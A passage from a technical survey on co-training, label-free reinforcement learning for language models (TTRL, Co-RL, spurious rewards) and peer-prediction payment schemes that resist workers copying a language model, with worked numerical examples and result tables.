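| Rank of the joint table | Higher than the number of labels | Look for another shared variable, then remove it from one source or group the tasks by it |
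| Four-source equations | One product is higher than the others | Find the dependent pair with a fifth source and count it as one source |
| Four-source equations | All products are equal | Continue to labelled tasks, since a model shared by three or four sources gives the same result |
| Opposite claims | Floor above zero | Treat the floor as the minimum false agreement, and reject the pair if it is already too high |
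| Opposite claims | Floor of zero | Draw no conclusion |
| Labelled sample of agreed answers | More errors than independence implies | Use the measured accuracy of agreed answers in place of the calculated one |
| Error correlation for each correct answer | Near zero, with a standard error of 0.05 or less | Use the two-source score and the rule for combining forecasts |
| Error correlation within difficulty groups | Falls to near zero | Keep both sources and score each group separately |
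| Error correlation within difficulty groups | Remains clearly positive | Replace a source, or pay only for what the reports share beyond the common cause |
| Wrong answers | Often match on unpopular options | Look for copying, a common model or a common document, and count the pair as one source until the cause is gone |

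## Training two models on each other's answers

Two reasonably independent sources can be used to train models as well as to set pay. Blum and Mitchell trained two small text classifiers this way in 1998. Since 2025, researchers have tried similar methods on language models, which contain far more knowledge before the training starts but are also more likely to share mistakes.

### Co-training before language models

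Blum and Mitchell's classifiers had to find the home pages of university courses among 1,051 web pages from four computer science departments. One classifier saw the words on each page, and the other saw the words in links pointing to it. Only 12 of the training pages had labels. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train both classifiers on the labelled pages.
2. Draw a pool of 75 unlabelled pages at random.
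3. Let each classifier label the four pages it is most confident about, one as a course page and three as other pages.
4. Add these pages to the labelled set, whether or not the new labels are right, and refill the pool.
5. Retrain both classifiers and repeat, for 30 rounds in total.

The table gives the error rates on test pages, averaged over five runs. The combined classifier multiplies the probabilities from the other two. Always answering "not a course page" would give an error rate of 22%.

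| Training | Words on the page | Words in links | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 labelled pages only | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

Conditional independence lets one classifier learn from another that is often wrong. Suppose B labels companies for A and is right 80% of the time. Whatever features A sees in a successful company, B calls it a success with probability 80%, so B's mistakes look like random noise to A. With enough companies, A can average out the noise and become more accurate than B. But if B misjudges the same companies as A, B's labels reinforce A's errors.

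Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-Training*, used the same assumption to bound the error of two predictors by how often they disagree. Among companies with the same outcome, suppose A is wrong with probability a and B with probability b, both below one half. Under conditional independence, they disagree with probability

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = a + b(1 − 2a),

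which is at least a. By symmetry it is also at least b. In the 80% example, the sources disagree on 32% of tasks and each is wrong on 20%. With an error correlation of 0.5, they would disagree on only 16%, so the bound would fail. The bound also doesn't cover two predictors that always answer "success". They never disagree, but both are wrong about every failure, which breaks the requirement that a and b are below one half.

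*Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2004) replaces independence with a weaker condition called expansion. Suppose each predictor is confident about 20% of the successes. If these two sets are independent, exactly one predictor is confident about 32% of the successes, and its answers on them can train the other. If the sets are identical, there are no such successes and training stops. Expansion requires that, for any pair of confident sets, the share of successes in exactly one set is at least some fixed fraction of the share in both or the share in neither, whichever is smaller. The sources can then depend on each other quite strongly, although training takes more rounds. To allow this weaker condition, the theory assumes that the predictors are never confident and wrong, which is not true of language models.

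*Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training under Data Scarcity and Distribution Shift* (Pan and Woodard, 2025) presents a newer convergence theorem for co-training. The paper bounds each predictor's next error by a weighted average of the two current errors, plus a constant, and concludes that the larger error shrinks by a fixed factor each round, up to that constant. This doesn't follow from the bound. If both predictors are wrong on 20% of items, every weighted average of their errors is also 20%, so the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement.

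Cao and colleagues' Max-MIG (2019) replaced the exchange of labels with the mutual information gain. An image classifier makes one forecast, an aggregator makes another from the annotators' labels, and training adjusts both models to raise the gain between their forecasts. The aggregator gives each annotator a weight for every combination of label and class, adds up the weights and converts the totals into probabilities. For independent annotators, the ideal weights are the logarithms of their accuracies and error rates. If one annotator copies another, the aggregator can give the copy zero weight, which is why copiers did little harm in the experiments described earlier. But if all the annotators mistake fluffy dogs for cats, the classifier will learn the same mistake.

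### Reward from a model's own majority answer

Language models can start without labelled examples because they already answer many questions correctly. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on questions with no answer key. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Responses that match the label get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The update rule, GRPO, makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those below average less likely. If every response to a question gets the same reward, that question has no effect.

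Training on the unlabelled questions of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 46.7% to 83.4% and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 48.6% to 63.7%. But the Qwen model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

On AIME 2024, a harder mathematics test, the majority answer was initially right only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain that wrong answers were so scattered that most didn't match the wrong label and correctly received 0. But most rewards can be correct even when every rewarded response is wrong. Suppose that, out of 100 responses, 10 are right, 16 share one wrong answer and 74 are wrong in different ways. The 74 scattered responses correctly receive 0, but only the 16 that share a wrong answer are rewarded.

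Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, prove that this kind of training strengthens whichever answer is ahead. They simplify each question to two possible answers, right and wrong. Training then pushes the model's probability of answering correctly towards 1 if it starts above one half, and towards 0 if it starts below. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the second case with a popular wrong answer whose share of the vote grows each round. Its remedy is to check answers with an outside tool before they count as labels.

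Taking more samples doesn't help when the model's most common answer is wrong. If the model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, the majority of five samples is wrong 68% of the time, and the majority of 65 is wrong about 95% of the time. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate this bias from the random variation caused by taking few samples. Their method reduces the harm from the random variation, but they note that the bias is generally impossible to detect without outside supervision.

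In one of Zuo and colleagues' tests, the average response after training was over 20 percentage points more accurate than the model's original majority vote. The two-answer model doesn't account for this, since in it training can only bring a model up to the accuracy of that vote. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the labels improve as the model does. The model may also learn general habits, such as finishing its answer within the token limit. On the easiest MATH-500 questions, the average response from a 1.5B Qwen model shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. The limit was 3,072, so some of the original responses had probably been cut off.

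### Reward from another model's majority answer

Yang and colleagues' method, Co-RL, published in August 2026, takes the label from a different model. With two models, each training step works as follows:

1. Both models answer the same unlabelled questions several times (12 times each in the language experiments).
2. For each question, find each model's most common answer.
3. Reward A's responses that match B's most common answer, and B's responses that match A's.
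4. Update each model separately with GRPO.

The two models share no parameters, and neither contributes to its own label. With three models, each is trained on labels from the next one in a ring.

Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that the two models answer a question correctly. B's vote pushes A towards the right answer if p_B is above one half and away from it if p_B is below one half. A's vote affects B in the same way. Yang and colleagues prove that both models end up right if p_A + p_B > 1 and both end up wrong if p_A + p_B < 1. The proof assumes equal learning rates and independent samples, and omits two features of GRPO that limit how far a model can change.

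In their example, A answers correctly with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.2 on half of the questions, and the reverse is true on the other half. Each model is right 55% of the time. If each trains on its own votes, it improves on the half it is good at and gets worse on the other, so both finish at 50%. The two models' probabilities add up to 1.1 on every question, so with Co-RL both finish at 100%. On each question, both models learn the better model's answer because that model changes more slowly. Nearly all of its responses are the same, which leaves GRPO little to reinforce. With three samples from each model, B's probability of 0.2 initially rises almost four times as fast as A's 0.9 falls.

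A small change in the probabilities, to 0.8 and 0.1, reverses the result. They now add up to 0.9, and both models finish with every answer wrong. If each model had trained on its own votes, it would still be right half the time. Yang and colleagues emphasize that Co-RL enlarges the set of starting points from which both models become right, but it equally enlarges the set from which both become wrong.

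When one model favours the right answer and the other favours the wrong one, Co-RL therefore helps only if the first model is more consistent. The table applies the theorem to two models that each favour the right answer on 80% of questions. Training each model on its own votes would leave both at 80% in every row.

| Error correlation | Both favour the right answer | Only one does | Neither does | Final accuracy with Co-RL |
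|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 64–96% |
| 0.25 | 68% | 24% | 8% | 68–92% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 16% | 12% | 72–88% |
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Accuracy rises to the higher figure if the model with the right answer is always the more consistent one, and falls to the lower figure if it never is. If the model with the right answer is more consistent on half of the disputed questions, Co-RL leaves accuracy at 80%. The error correlation therefore limits how much Co-RL can raise or lower accuracy.

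In mathematics, answers that a model gives consistently tend to be correct. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 responses from Qwen2.5-3B to each MATH-500 question. Frequent answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, but answers in between could be either. The link is weaker on difficult science questions. In Ding's experiments on GPQA Diamond, nearly half of a model's consistent answers were wrong.

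If A and B start as copies of the same model, p_A equals p_B and the condition becomes p > ½, the same as when a model trains on its own votes. The theorem therefore predicts no gain in final accuracy, but the copies may learn faster. With p = 0.6 and three samples each, the average push towards the right answer is about 48% stronger when the label comes from the other copy's samples. With p = 0.4, the push towards the wrong answer is stronger by the same amount.

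### Results as the models become more different

Yang and colleagues tested three versions of Co-RL on four models, training them on competition mathematics and testing them on seven benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science. They measured diversity by how often the two models' majority answers agreed at the end of training:

| Source of the label | Final agreement |
|---|---|
| The model itself (TTRL) | 100% |
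| A separately trained model from the same family | 79.8% |
| A model from a different family | 68.4% |
| A model from a different family, with one of the two seeing rephrased questions | 60.4% |

Average accuracy rose at each step, from 47.9% for TTRL to 49.8% for the most diverse version. Across 12 runs, the correlation between disagreement and improvement over TTRL was 0.88. But this doesn't prove that disagreement caused the gains, because each step also changed something besides diversity. Pairing Llama models with Qwen models gave the Llama models a stronger partner, and rephrased questions added variety to the training data.

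The stronger models also improved, so having a stronger partner can't explain all of the gains. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54.9% after TTRL and 58.2% after training with Llama-3.1-8B, although the Llama model started almost six points behind it. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.4% after training with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, but 55.8% when the 3B model only supplied labels and didn't learn.

Before training, models from different families also had more to learn from each other. Yang and colleagues gave several pairs of models 500 competition problems and took one response per problem from each model. For Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, exactly one model was right on 31.2% of the problems. For two runs of Qwen2.5-3B with different random seeds, the figure was still 22.0%. So much of the disagreement between two models is sampling noise, which a majority vote over one model's responses can remove.

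Co-RL's clearest advantage is stability. With TTRL, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy collapsed late in training, as wrong majority answers became more frequent and the model kept learning from them. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy declined steadily with TTRL. By the end of training, Co-RL was about 22 percentage points ahead on MATH-500 for both models.

In the main results, the most diverse version is only 2 to 5 points ahead of TTRL on that benchmark for the same models, so the TTRL scores presumably come from models saved before the decline. A designer without labelled questions would not know when to stop training, because under TTRL the model's agreement with its own vote can keep rising while its accuracy falls. Even a small labelled set would be enough to detect the drop in accuracy.

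Co-RL also trains two models instead of one, so for a fair comparison, Yang and colleagues trained both members of each pair separately with TTRL and combined their answers. Co-RL's combined answers were still more accurate by 2.0 to 3.1 percentage points. For single models, Co-RL's advantage on three mathematics benchmarks ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen2.5-3B to 10.1 for Llama-3.2-3B.

### What keeps the answers from becoming constant

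Co-RL is a form of naive agreement because it rewards agreement on the same question and subtracts nothing for agreement across different questions. If both models answered "7" to every question, every response would earn the same maximum reward, so GRPO would provide no signal to change the models and they would keep answering "7".

The models avoid this outcome because they start out answering sensibly. If B answers mathematics problems sensibly, its majority answer is rarely 7, so A would lose almost all its reward by always answering 7. Neither model would gain by switching to a constant answer on its own. GRPO also can reinforce only answers the model has already produced, and a penalty for moving too far from the original model slows any drift. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments on questions with images, agreement stayed well below 100% while the exchanged labels became more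 accurate.

This protection can disappear when there are only two possible answers and one is rare. Suppose that 10% of startups succeed, and that A and B are each right 80% of the time, whatever the outcome. If both answer honestly, they agree on 68% of companies. But B predicts failure for 74% of companies, so A gets more reward by always predicting failure. B then does better by always predicting failure too, and training could teach both models to ignore the companies.

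Dasgupta and Ghosh's subtraction solves this problem, as it did for the disappointed buyer. When A's evidence points to success, B predicts success with probability 38.5%, against a baseline of 26%, so answering "success" earns A 12.5 points on average, and answering "failure" loses 12.5. The designer can estimate the baselines from the other questions in a training batch. The subtraction would change very little in mathematics, where most questions have different answers. As with payments, it does not protect against shared errors that vary from question to question.

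### Gains from uninformative rewards

An improvement after training doesn't show that the reward contained useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five kinds of reward and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, which was 49.4% before training.

| What the reward depends on | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
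| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Whether the response puts an answer in the expected format | 13.8 |

Using the majority answer as the reward added fewer than six points over using a coin toss. Without that comparison, the majority answer looks like an excellent reward.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to the Qwen model's habit of writing computer code while reasoning, even though it can't run the code. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training increased the share with code from 65% to over 90%, whatever the reward. If the accuracy of each type stayed the same, an increase to 90% would raise overall accuracy by about 8 points, to about 58%. The increase in code therefore explains about 8 of the 21 points gained with random rewards, unless training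 also made the code more accurate.

In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues explain how random rewards can strengthen behaviour that is already common in a model. GRPO limits how far each update can change the probability of a token. This limit favours the common behaviour, so the updates from random rewards don't cancel out.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews this explanation and two others. One is that the model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. The other is that strong models improve under almost any training, since the bias from GRPO's limit may be too small to matter. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models.

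*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the usual test prompt lowers the Qwen base model's initial score because the model wasn't trained on that format. Some of the apparent gain in reasoning could therefore come from the model adapting to the format.

Random rewards can also help models other than Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on "questions" made of random tokens, so neither the questions nor the rewards contained any information about correct answers. When the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, random rewards raised the model's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%.

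These findings weaken the evidence for label-free training on Qwen models. Shao and colleagues found that deliberately wrong labels clearly improved Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four models in Yang and colleagues' main experiments. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models, and it worked consistently on Qwen models but often produced no gain on others. But Zuo and colleagues reported gains on Llama and Mistral models, so the result may depend on the training settings.

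The findings are less damaging to the comparison between Co-RL and TTRL, because both methods start from the same models and should benefit from the same habits. Co-RL also improved models outside the Qwen family. The table gives average accuracy on the seven benchmarks, using the most diverse version of Co-RL.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
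| None | 42.1% | 38.7% | 50.4% | 44.7% | 44.0% |
| TTRL | 47.3% | 43.1% | 54.9% | 46.1% | 47.9% |
| Co-RL | 49.3% | 43.9% | 58.3% | 47.7% | 49.8% |
| Correct answers | 47.4% | 43.0% | 57.9% | 47.1% | 48.9% |

For all four models, training on another model's votes gave better results than training on the correct answers. The votes can't contain more information about the truth than the correct answers do, so the difference must come from something else, possibly the rephrased questions or random variation between runs. Co-RL's advantage over TTRL is only about twice its advantage over training on correct answers, so it's hard to know how much of that advantage over TTRL comes from better labels.

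To test whether the other model's votes were informative, a designer can train another copy of each model with random rewards, given as often as the real ones. Only improvement beyond that copy's is evidence that they were. The test questions should be newer than the models' training data, and at least one model should come from a family that doesn't improve under random rewards. On AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models Shao and colleagues tested, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy clearly more than the other rewards did, which changed it by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

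### A second view from the same model

Training two models takes a lot of compute, so some methods try to get two views from one model. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) rephrase each question and use the majority answer to one version as the label for the other. In another variant, a slower-changing copy of the model supplies the labels. Both variants make it harder for a chance error to reinforce itself immediately.

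Rephrasing a question can remove errors that depend on its wording. If a model misreads an ambiguous phrase, it may answer correctly when the question is clearer. But if the model has learned something false, it will probably repeat it in both answers.

Training Qwen3-8B with rephrased questions raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 72.4% to 81.2%, compared with 79.8% for ordinary majority voting and 82.6% for training with correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 27.8% to 93.7%, above the 87.3% from training with correct answers. Most of this rise probably came from learning to present answers in the expected form, since a model that solves 72% of the competition problems in MATH-500 can presumably do school mathematics. On AIME 2024, rephrasing scored 15.1%, slightly below the 15.8% from ordinary majority voting.

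Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement in mathematics of 3.3 points over earlier label-free methods. Yang and colleagues found a smaller benefit from the slow-copy variant. The variant averaged 47.5% across their four models, below TTRL's 47.9%, but did better than TTRL on the two larger models.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to label a whole set of examples. Its method, internal coherence maximization, looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. The score adds up the log probability that the model gives each label after seeing all the other examples and their labels, then subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct.

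Trying every set of labels would take too long, so the algorithm builds one gradually. It starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises and sometimes if it falls, though less often as the search goes on. Finally, the designer fine-tunes the model on the labels.

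The table compares the accuracy of Llama models after training on different labels. The reference labels are the correct ones, except for helpfulness, where they come from crowdworkers.

| Task | The model's own labels | GPT-4o's labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| Recognizing true answers (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
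| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% |

Human annotators were right on only 60% of the blog posts, so the method can bring out abilities that people don't have. Wen and colleagues also took correct labels and corrupted them at random until they were only as accurate as the model's labels. The model's labels still worked better, perhaps because they fit its understanding of the task. This rules out one explanation, that the model is simply insensitive to wrong labels.

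Wen and colleagues then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, it matched a version trained on human labels, scoring higher for chat and safety and lower for mathematics and coding. The scores came from a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, which has the same developer. If the two models share preferences, the scores may partly reflect that similarity.

Like naive agreement, the method can favor giving every example the same label, because each label is then easy to predict from the others. When Wen and colleagues removed the penalty for contradictions, this rarely happened on TruthfulQA but almost always happened on the helpfulness task. The penalty works on the helpfulness task because the data contain each comparison in both directions, and "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. If the examples have no such logical links,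 a designer needs another way to exclude constant labels, such as fixing the share of each label in advance.

Even with the penalty, the method finds the concept most natural to the model, which may not be the one the designer wants. Wen and colleagues tested this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They asked the model only which poem was better, and the method did no better than guessing. An investor could have the same problem if the model labels startups as promising because their pitches are well written. The labels would be coherent and easy to predict from one another, so the investor could discover the error only by checking them against companies with known outcomes.

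## Paying only for information the shared model lacks

A score that rewards everything two reports have in common can give reporters a full bit per task for copying the same model's answers. The designer can avoid this by checking some answers against the truth and paying for accuracy. Alternatively, the designer can get the model's answer and pay only for agreement that this answer doesn't explain.

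### Checking a sample of answers

Gao and colleagues argued for the first approach. They proved that peer comparison alone can't guarantee honest work. If a payment scheme operates without information about how the reporters' signals are distributed, and it can elicit two kinds of signal, one kind must pay at least as well as the other, and that may be the low-effort kind. When the informative signal takes more effort, every reporter then prefers to report the low-effort one. *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020) extends the argument to low-effort signals that partly track quality, which better describes a language model's answers.

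Gao and colleagues' alternative is to pick a random share p of the tasks, pay reporters for matching a trusted evaluator on those, and pay a fixed amount on the rest. A reporter then does best by working, whatever the others do, if

p × (pay for working when checked − pay for copying when checked) ≥ cost of effort.

Suppose evaluating a company costs a reporter $2 in effort. A reporter who works is right 80% of the time, a model that anyone can copy is right 60% of the time, and the designer pays $50 for each correct answer on a checked company. Working earns an average of $40 per check, $10 more than copying, so the designer must check at least 20% of the companies to cover the $2 of effort.

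Gao and colleagues proved that, for every scheme they examined, peer comparison on the unchecked companies doesn't reduce the number of checks needed to make honesty pay everyone better than copying. In the example, suppose the designer pays $50 times Dasgupta and Ghosh's score on each unchecked company. Two copiers earn $25 per company, while two honest reporters earn only $9. The designer must now check 69% of companies before honesty pays both reporters more, and 75% before a reporter whose partner copies would rather work.

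The comparison is less one-sided if the reporters expect each other to work. A then earns $7 by working, after subtracting the cost of effort, and $3 by copying, even with no checks. Peer comparison is enough to make honesty an equilibrium, so the designer needs the checks only to make copying less attractive.

*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) identifies three assumptions behind the 2016 result. The first is that a reporter's total payment is the sum of the payments for each task, which rules out tournaments. The second is that the size of the payments is fixed, although a designer who offered $500 per correct answer instead of $50 would need to check only 2% of companies. The third is that reporters who do no work all see exactly the same signal.

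Xu and colleagues rate a peer-prediction scheme by the share of tasks a designer would have to check to motivate reporters equally well. They simulated 50 workers competing for tournament prizes. At a moderate level of effort, schemes based on mutual information motivated workers as well as checking slightly less than 50% of tasks would, while simply rewarding matching answers was equivalent to checking more than 60%. But the simulated workers always reported honestly, and their answers became more like random guesses as they worked less. If idle workers could instead coordinate on a shared answer that paid better than honest work, the equivalent share would fall to zero.

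Spot checks don't give reporters a reason to work when the model is as accurate as they are. If both are right 80% of the time, copying the model earns as much as working, however many answers are checked. The designer still wants reporters to work, because independent reports would make the combined answer more accurate. One solution is to ask for forecasts and score the checked ones with a proper scoring rule. A reporter can then raise their expected logarithmic score from −0.500 to −0.374 by combining their own evidence with the model's answer.

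### Paying experts for what others miss

In *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) responded to the 2016 objection by adding the assumption that people who know more about a task also know what less informed people will say. Their example is the question of which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. Someone who knows this can probably also predict that most people will say Florida, so paying them to match other people would lead them to say Florida too.

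Their model arranges signals in levels, and a reporter who obtains a signal also gets the cheaper ones below it. In peer grading, the levels might be an essay's length, its writing style and its quality. Graders report the signals they obtained, and A's pay is the sum over levels m of

α_m × I(A's reports; B's report at level m | B's reports at the cheaper levels).

Here I is mutual information and α_m is the rate of pay for that level. Because of the condition after the bar, A earns nothing at the quality level for information already in B's reports on length and writing.

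In Kong and Schoenebeck's example, half of the essays are good, and writing and quality are either both good or both bad in 80% of them. Length is unrelated to either. Graders judge length correctly every time, writing 90% of the time and quality 70% of the time. The table shows how much information A's signals provide about B's, in nats.

| What A observes | B's length signal | B's writing signal, given length | B's quality signal, given length and writing | Total |
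|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.6931 | 0 | 0 | 0.6931 |
| Length and writing | 0.6931 | 0.2218 | 0.0041 | 0.9190 |
| Length, writing and quality | 0.6931 | 0.2259 | 0.0115 | 0.9305 |

If the designer paid for the total, judging the quality would raise a grader's pay by about 1%. But judging the quality multiplies the amount in the quality column by 2.8, so the designer can motivate careful grading by setting a high rate for that column.

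Suppose the two most efficient graders need 2 units of effort to judge the writing and 5 to judge the quality. Kong and Schoenebeck calculate payment rates of about 424 per nat for quality, 0.56 for writing and almost nothing for length. At these rates, a grader earns 5 for judging quality but only 1.86 for judging writing, so the two efficient graders judge quality. The other eight graders, who would need 10 units of effort, do nothing.

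The high rate also makes pay unpredictable. If the designer paid for quality with a logarithmic score like ln K, the pay for one essay would have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of about 64. Graders would need to grade many essays before their total pay reflected their work.

When each grader has only a few tasks, Kong and Schoenebeck use a version based on total variation:

1. Pick an essay at random, and keep only the essays that have the same length and writing reports from B.
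2. Among those essays, reward A when A's and B's quality reports match on the same essay.
3. Subtract the matches between A's report on one essay and B's report on another.

If B gives the writing grade again as the quality grade, B's quality reports are the same within each group, and the subtraction cancels any reward for matching them. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that honesty is a best reply when the other graders are honest. If the rates also make the highest level worthwhile for at least two graders of each essay, all graders do best by choosing the level that pays them most after accounting for their effort.

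The assumption about experts fails if less informed graders agree on a secret code. In Kong and Schoenebeck's example, the graders report according to the third letter of the third word, which an expert would have no reason to know. They also suggest that the designer could use machine learning to obtain the signals that take less effort. A language model's answer is one such signal, because the designer can ask the model directly.

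### Comparing reports only where the model's answer is the same

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, apply this idea to workers who may copy a language model. Their method is a conditioned version of correlated agreement. For yes-or-no questions it works as follows:

1. Ask the model each question, and group the questions by its answer, Z.
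2. Within each group, find how often A and B match on the same question.
3. Subtract how often A's answer to one question matches B's answer to another question in the group.
4. Average the results, weighting each group by its share of the questions.

The expected score is

Σ_z P(z) [P(A = B | z) − Σ_r P(A = r | z) P(B = r | z)],

where r runs over the possible answers. Zhang and colleagues equate this with the total-variation information between the reports given Z, but it is actually half of that.

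If A always reports Z, A's report is the same for every question in a group. It therefore matches B's answer to the same question exactly as often as B's answer to a different question in the group, so the score is zero whatever B does. The next table gives the scores in points when the model is right 80% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the reporters' errors.

| What A and B do | Accuracy of each | Unconditioned score | Conditioned score |
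|---|---|---|---|
| Both copy the model | 80% | 50 | 0 |
| One copies and the other works | 80% | 18 | 0 |
| Both work independently | 80% | 18 | 11.5 |
| Both copy, but each independently corrects half of the model's errors | 90% | 40 | 8 |
| Both are always right | 100% | 50 | 32 |

Reporters no longer profit from copying the model, but the conditioned score doesn't always rise with accuracy. Two reporters who use the model and correct half of its errors are right more often than two who work independently, yet they earn less. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work to distinguish harmful copying from productive use of a model.

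Conditioning also removes the disadvantage that Gao and colleagues found in combining peer comparison with spot checks. Their result requires that, without checks, reporters earn more by using the low-effort signal than by being honest. That requirement isn't met in the earlier example, where the model is right 60% of the time. If the designer pays $50 times the conditioned score, honest reporters earn $8.64 per unchecked company and copiers earn nothing. Copying is still an equilibrium, since A earns nothing by working if B copies. But checking 20% of companies is enough to end that equilibrium, compared with 75% under the unconditioned score.

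### When copies are not exact

A worker and the designer may get different answers when they sample the same model. An earlier section described a model that is always right on 64% of tasks, always wrong on 4% and guesses on the other 32%. If A, B and the designer each sample it separately, A and B earn 10.9 points by copying its answers, almost as much as the 11.5 that honest reporters earn. The designer's single sample doesn't show which tasks the model is guessing on.

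In this case, the designer can solve this by sampling the model many times on each task and grouping tasks by how often it answers 1. Within each group, the copiers' samples are independent, so the copiers earn nothing, while honest reporters still earn 8.5 points. The remedy requires more queries and works only if the designer samples the model the same way the copiers do.

Zhang and colleagues' strong guarantee requires two conditions to hold at least approximately:

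- Given the designer's sample, a copier's answer says nothing more about the truth.
- Given the truth and the designer's sample, two copiers' answers are independent.

No strategy can then gain more than a margin that depends on how far the conditions are from holding exactly. The margin grows quickly with these errors, reaching 0.28 with two possible answers and an error of 0.01 in each condition. In the 80% example with an 80% accurate model, the total-variation information between honest reports is 0.23, which is less than this margin, so the guarantee provides no protection.

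A weaker condition is enough against what Zhang and colleagues call naive strategies, in which a worker does honest work on some questions and copies or answers at random on the rest. Given the designer's sample, two honest reports must share more information than two copied answers do, and more than a copied answer shares with an honest report. The single-sample example above barely meets this condition.

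This doesn't protect against a worker who first evaluates the question and then blends the result with the model's answer. Suppose the copiers' model flags 5% of companies for a reason unrelated to success, and the designer's samples contain no information about these flags. A and B each report success if their own evidence favours it or the model has flagged the company. Their accuracy falls from 80% to 78.5%, but their score rises from 18 to 19.5 points. The weaker condition holds, because reporting the flags alone would earn only 9.5 points.

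Zhang and colleagues give a different counterexample, in which one signal is reliable when it is 0 and the other when it is 1. With the numbers they use, a worker's own judgement depends on the model's answer even once the truth is known, which their assumptions don't allow. The example with the flags has no such dependence, so their conclusion still holds.

### Tests on crowdsourced labels

Zhang and colleagues tested these conditions on two sets of human judgements. In one, five workers labelled each of 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, two ordinary labellers and two experts compared pairs of chatbot answers to 10,461 prompts. Five language models then answered every question three times. One answer served as the designer's sample, and the others served as the copiers' samples.

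The two independence hypotheses failed even for repeated samples from one model. On the preference data, the total-variation mutual information between two samples, given a third, was 0.23 to 0.26, compared with about 0.05 for random answers. On the hatefulness data, it was only 0.03 to 0.08.

The weaker ordering generally held when the designer conditioned on the same model that the copiers used. On hatefulness, the mutual information between two people's labels, given the model's answer, was 0.16 to 0.19, clearly higher than between two copies. The only exception was GPT-4 on the preference data, where it was 0.256 between two copies and 0.225 between two people. When the designer's sample came from a different model, a copied answer often remained much more closely related to human labels than a random answer would be.

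Zhang and colleagues then replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied a model, up to 20% answered at random and up to 20% mostly gave the most common label. The table shows the AUC, which here is the probability that an original worker scores higher than a cheater, with the 10th percentile across different mixtures of cheaters in brackets. The copiers used GPT-4.

| Labels | Unconditioned score | Estimated error rates | Conditioned score |
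|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.81 (0.70) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensiveness | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.89 (0.82) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxicity | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Preferences | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.85 (0.77) |

The method in the third column estimates each worker's error rates by assuming that workers' errors are independent. Conditioning helped most on the preference data, the one setting where the weaker ordering failed. This was possible because copiers were a minority, so the score mostly compared them with workers who had not copied. If most workers had copied GPT-4, the copiers would probably have scored higher than the honest workers.

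The conditioned score wasn't always the best. When the copiers used GPT-3.5 on the preference data, the estimated error rates gave an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.91 for the conditioned score. But the conditioned score was more consistent across models and mixtures of cheaters. It also usually beat the unconditioned score when the designer had the model's answers to only half the questions.

The tests treated all the original workers as honest, although some may have used a model. The simulated cheaters also used only naive strategies, so the tests don't show how well the score detects workers who blend a model's answer with their own.

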